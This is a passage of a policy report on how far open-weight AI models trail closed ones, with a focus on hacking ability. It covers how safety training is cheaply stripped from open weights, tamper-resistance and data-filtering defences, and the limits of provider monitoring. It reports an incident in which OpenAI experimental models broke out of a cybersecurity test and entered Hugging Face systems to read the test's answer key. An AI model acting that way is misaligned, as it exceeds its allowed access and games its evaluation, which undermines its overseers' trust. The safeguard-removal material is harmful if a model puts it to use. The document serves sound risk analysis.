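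Models with the same overall score can also differ in ways that matter for safety. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same score of 47, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). But M4 scored higher on changes to large software projects (33% to 25%), and K3.1 Pro scored higher on command-line tasks (68% to 56%). 快科技 reported that Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 59 on the same overall index. Converting that 12-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 47.

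The measured lag also depends on when the models are tested. An open-weight developer's lag is shortest on the day it publishes and grows as closed laboratories release better models, so a test at launch gives a lower figure than an average over the following months. The result also depends on how much effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. AISI did not tune the open models or look for the best way to prompt them, both of which an attacker would have every reason to do, and it thinks it slightly underestimated what the models can do.

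### Closed models that outsiders cannot use

All these estimates use the best publicly available closed model as the frontier, but companies often have better models that they have not released. Epoch AI's database lists one such model, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without a score. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch thinks unreleased models probably make the true gap longer than four months.

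Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until April and then sells access. An open-weight model matches it in August. Measured from the April release, the lag is four months, but the company had the capability for seven. A hospital that wants to use the new model to repair its software can't start until April, so it has four months to prepare. A government comparing its own laboratories with a rival's would care about the full seven months.

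Delayed releases of closed models could also make open developers appear to catch up when they have not. If closed companies began holding their models two months longer before release, and open-weight developers kept improving at the same pace, the measured lag would shrink by two months.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot put its open-weight model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

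The institutes first used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was greatest at the most serious level, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

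The second test used the simulated company network that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. Real networks are harder targets than the simulation, which had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had left open.

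Kimi K3 attempted all of this work despite its refusal training. The institutes switched off the companies' filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than they gave in the tests.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They could not measure how much more dangerous the model would become once people could fine-tune it, which is one of the main things a regulator would want to know before a release. The assessment still gave defenders an early and specific warning, but it left almost no time to act if the result had been worse.

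Evaluations of open-weight models usually come after release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December, 36 days later. By then DeepSeek had already released V3.2. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro within a week of its release, but anyone could already download the model. Rankings also go out of date quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and in October Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 first.

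### What distillation contributes

Open-weight developers could be catching up partly by training on the outputs of closed models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips that American export rules bar it from having. Both accusations come from an official of a rival government, and neither shows how much Kimi K3 gained.

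The Decoder argues that the test results fit the first accusation. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general benchmarks but did much worse on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so Claude's answers to ordinary users contain many examples of good programming but few of serious hacking. A model trained on those answers would therefore learn programming better than hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

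Other results fit this explanation less well. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on furniture assembly, a topic that companies have no safety reason to filter. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed older American models on software engineering as well as on hacking. Open models may do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks, with or without distillation.

Developers also have other ways to catch up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation for Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch's index. Distillation could account for some of the saving in computation, as could better training methods that any laboratory can read about or invent. MiniMax attributes M4's progress partly to a design that cuts the memory needed for long conversations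 to a quarter. It also used 20% as much computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, as for pre-training. M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 19 for its predecessor, M3.

A laboratory that relied on distillation alone could follow closely behind closed companies but would struggle to overtake them, because it would have to wait for a closed model's release, collect its outputs and then train on them. Closed companies could lengthen the wait by detecting and blocking large-scale collection, or by keeping their best models in-house. These measures would have little effect on a laboratory that was improving mainly through its own research.

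### Why release cadence matters

The lag includes both the time a laboratory needs to develop a capability and the time until its next release. In a simple model, the second part shrinks as the number of laboratories grows. Suppose k laboratories each publish every m months, with their releases evenly staggered, so that a new release appears every m/k months. If a capability comes within reach of all the laboratories at a random moment, the average wait until one of them publishes it is half that interval, or m/(2k) months.

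If one laboratory releases an open-weight model every three months, the average wait for the next release is 1.5 months. With six such laboratories on evenly staggered schedules, the wait falls to about a week. If one of the six stopped publishing, the average wait would rise by only a day and a half. This is why one developer's restraint, such as Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, does little by itself when several others are equally capable.

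Real releases are less regular. Developers published 18 of the models in the first table between 20 January 2025 and 24 April 2026, on average 27 days apart. The releases came in clusters, including three in the 17 days to 24 April 2026, with long gaps between them. If a capability became reachable on a random day in that period, the average wait for the next release would have been about 18 days, compared with about 13 days if releases had been evenly spaced.

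Both calculations assume that every laboratory could publish the new capability in its next release. In practice only one or two may be able to, and the wait is then closer to the 1.5-month wait for a single laboratory. More frequent releases also don't shorten the time open-weight laboratories need to work out how to match a closed model, so if that takes four months, the lag will be at least four months.

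If six laboratories each released a model every three months, evaluators would have a new one to test about every two weeks. CAISI took 36 days to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking. At that pace, an institute would have to test two or three models at a time to keep up. A one-week test is fast enough, but the week spent on Kimi K3 covered only part of one field.

### Evidence that would settle whether the lag is shrinking

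Current estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones do not show a trend, because they were made in such different ways. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Epoch's later estimate for hacking, six to seven months, is at the top of AISI's newer range, but it comes from different tests and a different model.

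A better test would give the same unpublished tasks to every leading model, open and closed, soon after its release. The evaluator would allow each model the same number of tokens, put equal effort into getting its best performance, and date open models from the publication of their weights. Hacking and biology would need separate results, because a model can match the frontier in general ability long before it does so in a dangerous skill. AISI is well placed to run this test for hacking because it has tested models since 2023 and plans to continue with Kimi K3 and later releases. Testing four or five more open models on its existing tasks would show whether the improvement from 2025 to 2026 was more than chance.

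The most informative result would be the date when an open-weight model matches the closed models of April 2026. That month, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not predict when open models would make the same jump. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 has already matched Mythos. But Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3, launched in August, is level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

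ExploitBench offers a clear way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at exploiting flaws. By July 2026, the leading American models could take full control of the target using about half of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. If an open-weight model first matched them in January 2027, it would be at least six months behind on that skill. Measuring the full gap would also require closed laboratories to disclose when their internal models first reached the same level.

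## Whether safety training survives once weights are public

Safety training seldom survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Since 2023 researchers have removed refusals from open-weight models with as many as a trillion weights, in some cases using a few dozen examples or less than $200 of computing. But removing refusals does not teach a model anything new, and OpenAI had much less success when it tried to add dangerous skills to gpt-oss-120b. The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which has worked in experiments on biology but is harder to apply to hacking.

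### Why refusals come off easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, where the data may include virology papers. Later safety training changes how the model replies to dangerous questions but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Someone who has the weights can therefore remove the refusals with far less training than it would take to teach the model virology.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at Far.ai measured models' knowledge separately from their willingness to help with attacks. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They recorded which of the four options the model rated most likely, so that a refusal could not hide its knowledge. To measure willingness, they made 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical and computer attacks,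 and another AI model judged whether each reply complied.

The researchers then removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama-3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' scores on the knowledge questions.

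Dombrowski and colleagues combined the two measurements into a rough score for what a malicious user could get out of a model:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

A model that answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 4% of dangerous requests scores 0.03 (0.85 × 0.04). If its compliance rises to 90%, it scores 0.77, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. A smaller model with 55% accuracy would score only 0.50 at the same level of compliance. These accuracies are roughly those of the largest and smallest Llama-3 models, and the difference between them is why the gap between a model with safeguards and one without widens with size. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

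The score is calculated as if a model were as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the risk. But random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, which inflates the small models' scores most, so the true gap may widen faster than the measured one. Both model families are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release would miss this trend. The larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably, so the danger from the unaltered versions stayed roughly constant as size increased.

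### What it costs to remove refusals

In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published their experiment fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore accidentally damage the model's safety training and then publish the adapted version.

Other groups soon reported similar findings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of these studies, including one by Yang and colleagues that needed about 100 examples. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service, but removal is much cheaper when the weights are public.

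The table adds results from two sources published in 2026. Adam Hadley, founder of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reviewed the evidence in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. The Financial Times ran its own tests in May with the AI safety company Alice, and its report also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

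| Model | Effort | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights (2023) | Less than $200 of computing on one graphics card | Refused about 1% of requests | Combating Terrorism Center |
| Llama-3, several sizes (2025) | 51 examples, or an edit to the weights without training | Complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 (2026) | Less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware | Answered questions it had refused, including one about lethal doses of ricin | The Irish Times |
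| Gemma 4, from Google (2026) | Within 90 minutes of the model's release | Lost its safeguards, according to the person who removed them | The Irish Times |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion weights (2026) | Not stated | Researchers demonstrated targeted removal | Combating Terrorism Center |

Removing safeguards now takes less skill, as well as little money. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it used to take a more informed and persistent person. The developer of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. Those figures are the developer's own, but Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

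Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at ordinary work. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though larger models lost less. Editing the weights directly had almost no effect on quality. Hadley cautions that removal is less certain to work on the largest models and often degrades them.

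Compliance matters only if the answers are useful. The Financial Times reported that an altered Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room, but did not report whether the answer was correct. In the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and ran equivalent web searches to see what a competent person could have found without the model. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine of those 15 gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

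Two of the 27 models were altered versions that other people had posted on mainstream download sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but the pilot got these rates without trying to trick any model or asking again after a refusal.

Unaltered models also performed poorly. Across the whole pilot, the models fully refused only 57% of requests, and in another 15% of replies they warned about the danger but still supplied the information. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model made in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. An open model can therefore be as hard to misuse as a closed one at release.

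Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Bengio and colleagues say attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's controls would make the search harder.

### What OpenAI learned by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it can already do. Teaching it new dangerous skills requires suitable data, expertise and more computing power. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 because, according to the model card, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals or "directly optimize for harm".

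In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training systems and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To approximate the best this attacker could do, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

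They then trained the model to do better on biology with access to the web and gave it four in-house tests. One asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned one scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts. The fine-tuned model remained worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

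OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level for biology. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average. The fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

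Training the model to hack achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice challenges like those in security competitions, then tested it on harder ones. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Several other attempts to improve the results each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That might suit someone looking for software flaws in private, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden.

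Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding web access. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so ending refusals could not reveal any hidden ability there, and web searches rarely helped. It failed those tasks mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

The hacking result is a poor guide to current models because open-weight developers have since made progress on long tasks. Fine-tuning might improve hacking ability more in a model such as Kimi K3, which had already completed a simulated network attack without it.

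Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. This makes their conclusion that gpt-oss added little marginal risk more conservative. But they also had relatively little specialist training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed before training, all of which could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

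METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiment's methods. OpenAI restricted the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and adopted nine of METR's 17. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would put a model in the "High" category, though OpenAI said it had set them internally in advance. The missing scores matter because o3 was close to "High". It had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the judgement that it was below "High", and that gpt-oss was therefore safe to release, depended heavily on the fourth.

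OpenAI also assumed that the attacker would work alone. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining, but METR's review did not cover this case.

### Defences built into the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A defence can therefore only make removal slower, more expensive or more dependent on scarce data. Developers have tried three main approaches.

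**Tamper-resistant training** tries to make later fine-tuning ineffective. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks fail. Papers proposing these methods often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but independent testers have found them much easier to defeat. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

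One likely reason is that each defence prepares a model for a narrow set of attacks, and an outsider can use a different attack. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers competing on quality have a reason not to use them.

**Unlearning** is further training, done after pre-training, that is meant to suppress a model's dangerous knowledge, such as what it knows about biological weapons. If this worked, removing the model's refusals would reveal little. In practice, unlearning algorithms have also failed within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that they hide much of the knowledge without erasing it. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, but this can disturb the models' other beliefs, and models do not reliably repeat the false information when questions are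 reworded.

**Filtering data before training** keeps a model from learning harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The institute says this was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

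OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering of training data achieves little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. This is weaker evidence against the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection is a much weaker measure than removing everything on a subject.

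Filtering appears to work for broad fields of knowledge but not for simple behaviours such as toxic language, or for very narrow scientific topics. It may be least useful against hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers to write and repair secure software.

A filtered model can also get the missing information from outside sources. Casper and colleagues note that a model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Experts usually search better than novices, so a filtered model may also search badly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that a model trained without information about a danger may also fail to detect when someone is using it for a malicious purpose.

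The evidence for filtering also comes from fewer independent sources than it appears. Bengio and colleagues take the tenfold figure from *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper co-wrote both that study and the review of open technical problems. Anthropic separately found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, which gives the general result some independent support. But nobody has shown that the tenfold advantage holds for a model the size of Kimi K3, and larger models may need more thorough filtering.

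### What changes when releases are frequent

Removing a model's refusals takes one person with the right skills, and everyone else can download the result. Hadley notes that someone could also run an altered frontier model as an online service from a country with lax rules, and its customers would need neither the hardware nor the ability to alter a model.

Removal methods also carry over from one model to the next. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same two methods on both model families they tested. The developer of the removal tool altered Gemma 4 on the day it came out without having to invent a new method. Hadley thinks removal gets harder as models get larger, but large models have still lost their safeguards within days of release.

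Defenders have to repeat much more of their work. Each time a developer trains a new model from scratch, it has to filter the data again, and it may not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run. It also has to adapt tamper-resistant training and unlearning to the new model, and each version needs new tests because a defence that worked on one may fail on another. OpenAI had to be able to act on METR's suggestions within 14 business days. If an outside institute spent that long on each major release, it would be busy about 70% of the time at the recent pace of about one release a month.

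If a good defence existed, more frequent releases could help spread it, because new models replace old ones quickly and most users would soon have a protected version. But an attacker can choose any model, including an older one or one from a developer that skipped the defence. If six laboratories publish equally capable models and five filter out dangerous biology, the attacker can use the sixth. The defence would help against attackers only once protected models became clearly better than any unprotected one, or if every leading developer adopted it.

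The pace of releases also affects how much is exposed when someone removes a model's refusals. Removing them gives users access to whatever knowledge is in the weights, so the same inexpensive method yields a more dangerous model each time the underlying model improves. Wallace and colleagues also worry that small increases in risk add up over a series of releases, and they concluded that developers should consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

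### How developers test, and what a durable safeguard would have to show

Few developers publish the tests that would reveal these problems. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They checked each family against four criteria for evaluating the risks specific to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

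In the gpt-oss study, the developer tried to remove its own model's safeguards and published the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from harmful fine-tuning before release. Hadley wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards, but this overlooks the gpt-oss study.

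Many developers of open-weight models may have had few tamper-resistant safeguards to test. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed none on the open models of Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba. That month, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described technical protections for open-weight models as "immature".

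Researchers do not yet agree on how to test such protections. *TamperBench* (2026) found that studies used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. However, a developer could train a model to resist those nine kinds while leaving it vulnerable to others.

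A convincing test of a safeguard's durability would start before release and give the full weights to a team that did not help build the safeguard. The team would have a stated budget and could choose its own methods, including ones the safeguard was not designed to resist. It would need time to adjust them, because small changes in settings have defeated safeguards that seemed strong. The team would then measure what the altered model could do, with and without web access and relevant documents, and how often it refused. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model without the safeguard would show how much protection the safeguard added and how much it reduced ordinary ability.

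The developer would publish in advance the level of dangerous ability that counted as failure, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. The main result would be the least money, time and expertise needed for a successful attack. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. A defence that raised the cost from $50 to $5,000 would be a hundredfold improvement, but a ransomware gang could still afford the attack. A defence that withstood the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study would be a real obstacle to most criminals, though probably not to a government.

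Even then, the result would be provisional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model can do. Other teams would need to repeat the attacks as new methods appeared, so a safeguard should withstand many months of attacks on a research model before a developer relies on it to publish a dangerous model.

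## What provider monitoring achieves when open alternatives exist

Users can train most safeguards out of a model's weights, so much of the remaining protection against misuse comes from controls on providers' servers. These controls expose some serious attackers and let companies give defenders the best models first. But they cover only people who use a monitored service, and by late 2026 criminals were attacking organisations with open-weight models that cost far less than closed ones. Hosting providers could monitor many of these users, but there is little sign so far that they do it well.

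### What a provider does with a suspicious request

Suppose a customer asks a closed model to find a way into a hospital's network. The provider's first control is a filter, usually a smaller AI model that estimates how likely a request or answer is to cause harm. The filter can block the exchange, or let it through and flag it. The provider also logs the conversation and links the account to others, because ten accounts with the same payment card may belong to one person who has split an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

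An investigator then reads the flagged conversations. One request to scan a hospital's network could come from its own security staff, but a hundred such requests in a weekend, aimed at hospitals in four countries, probably come from an attacker. The provider can ban the linked accounts, adjust its filter to catch the same method elsewhere, warn the hospitals, and share its findings with the police and other AI companies.

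Anthropic's records show how much a provider can learn from monitoring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in an analysis of Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence, describes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an automated attack platform by connecting it to outside tools. In what is probably the same case, ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, reports that the group had China's backing and that AI agents did 80–90% of the work in each operation, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. Anthropic could see this division of labour because the group's instructions passed through its servers. By publishing the case, it also told other companies what to look for.

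However, monitoring did not prevent those intrusions. It also seems to have failed in a case that Google's Threat Intelligence Group confirmed in May 2026. According to The Next Web, a criminal used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor login, build a working attack and use it before any defender knew of the flaw. The strongest models were all closed at the time, so the request probably went through some company's filters.

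### When filters stop a defender

Filters also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems, an AI agent that had entered through a malicious dataset and spent a weekend moving between groups of internal servers and collecting access credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security team tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events.

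The team first sent the log through APIs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The provider's filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

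Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. It does not regard the episode as an argument against filters on hosted models.

The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own experimental models, which had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered Hugging Face's systems to read the test's answer key. No outside customer was involved, so checking customers' identities or banning their accounts would not have helped. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion.

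Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. These cases show that false alarms can lead security teams to stop using monitored services, and that special access is of little use to a company that has to apply for it during an attack. They do not show how often filters turn away honest users.

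### The substitution argument

Hugging Face switched to an open model when the filters on closed models interfered with its work, and attackers can do the same. Provider monitoring can therefore stop an attack only if the attack requires a more capable model than the best open one, or if the attacker uses a closed model when an open one would be enough. Saxe doubts that serious attackers will stay with closed models. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that companies' guardrails will not work in the long term, and points to small open models that people can run on their own computers.

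The lag between closed and open models affects the share of attackers that closed providers can see. Suppose 120 attackers are each planning a different attack, and closed models became able to help with ten more of these attacks each month over the past year. If open models trail by eight months, they can help with the 40 attacks that closed models could already help with eight months ago. The other 80 attackers need a closed model. If a quarter of the 40 who could switch keep using closed models, out of habit or because they don't know how to use an open one, closed providers can see 90 of the 120 attackers.

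| Lag | Attackers who need a closed model | Attackers who could switch but stay | Share that closed providers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 80 | 10 | 75% |
| 4 months | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 months | 20 | 25 | 38% |
| None | 0 | 30 | 25% |

If L is the lag in months and s is the proportion of possible switchers who stay, the share is

L/12 + s(1 − L/12).

As the lag approaches zero, the share falls towards s, and providers see only the people who have not bothered to switch.

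The example assumes that every attack needs a model less than a year old, but many attacks are possible with much less capable models. If we add another 120 attackers who could use older models, and a quarter of them stay with closed ones, providers would see 50% of all attackers with an eight-month lag and 38% with a four-month lag. The lag matters less here because half of the attackers don't need a recent model.

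Google's case suggests that a provider can also detect an attacker without stopping them. However, the example covers only the number of attackers, not the damage they do. If the few attacks that need the newest models are also the most destructive, monitoring those few could still prevent much of the harm.

### Which models attackers use

The most direct official evidence comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November 2026 by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used programs that security testers had built to let AI agents probe a network. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they combined these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Some victims suffered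 outages, and others had their systems compromised.

Resellers sell access to models through accounts that the user did not open. When the model is closed, its provider can still filter and log the requests, but the name on the account does not identify the attacker. If the provider bans the account, the reseller can supply another. Resale therefore weakens identity checks and bans more than filters. The NCSC does not specify how many attackers bought resold access and how many used open models.

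The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its view that the tools used by the AI agents give a typical attacker no new capability. AI changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. This fits the second version of the example, in which many attackers do not need frontier models.

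The security company CrowdStrike reports a similar pattern. Its analyst Eric Loui said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Even easily available models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful hacking tools when attackers combine them with good supporting software. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," Loui said, according to Johnson. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

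The rise the NCSC observed began soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but Loui's remark about older models makes it doubtful that this release was the main cause. The spread of ready-made attack software could explain the timing equally well.

Criminals were interested in open models before then. A security consultant told the news site Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The following month, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described underground markets that sold altered models and AI-powered hacking services. Forum posts and advertisements show demand, but they are poor evidence of how many attacks succeeded.

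#### Cost

Price gives attackers a reason to switch to open models even if monitoring does not worry them. When AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models, it also calculated what the tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at a simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
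| One long attempt at a simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than the closed model it most resembled. This figure leaves out every task that either model sometimes failed, so it is weak evidence about the cost of difficult attacks. V4 Pro's cheap attempts at the network attack also made less progress. But a criminal who wants to try the same simple attack on thousands of organisations can accept many failures at $1.19 each. Price matters less to someone who has stolen access to a closed model.

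The models' own refusals were hardly an obstacle. V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

#### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Open models can also do work that until recently required rare expertise or special access to a frontier model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for Firefox before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw in the version people still use.

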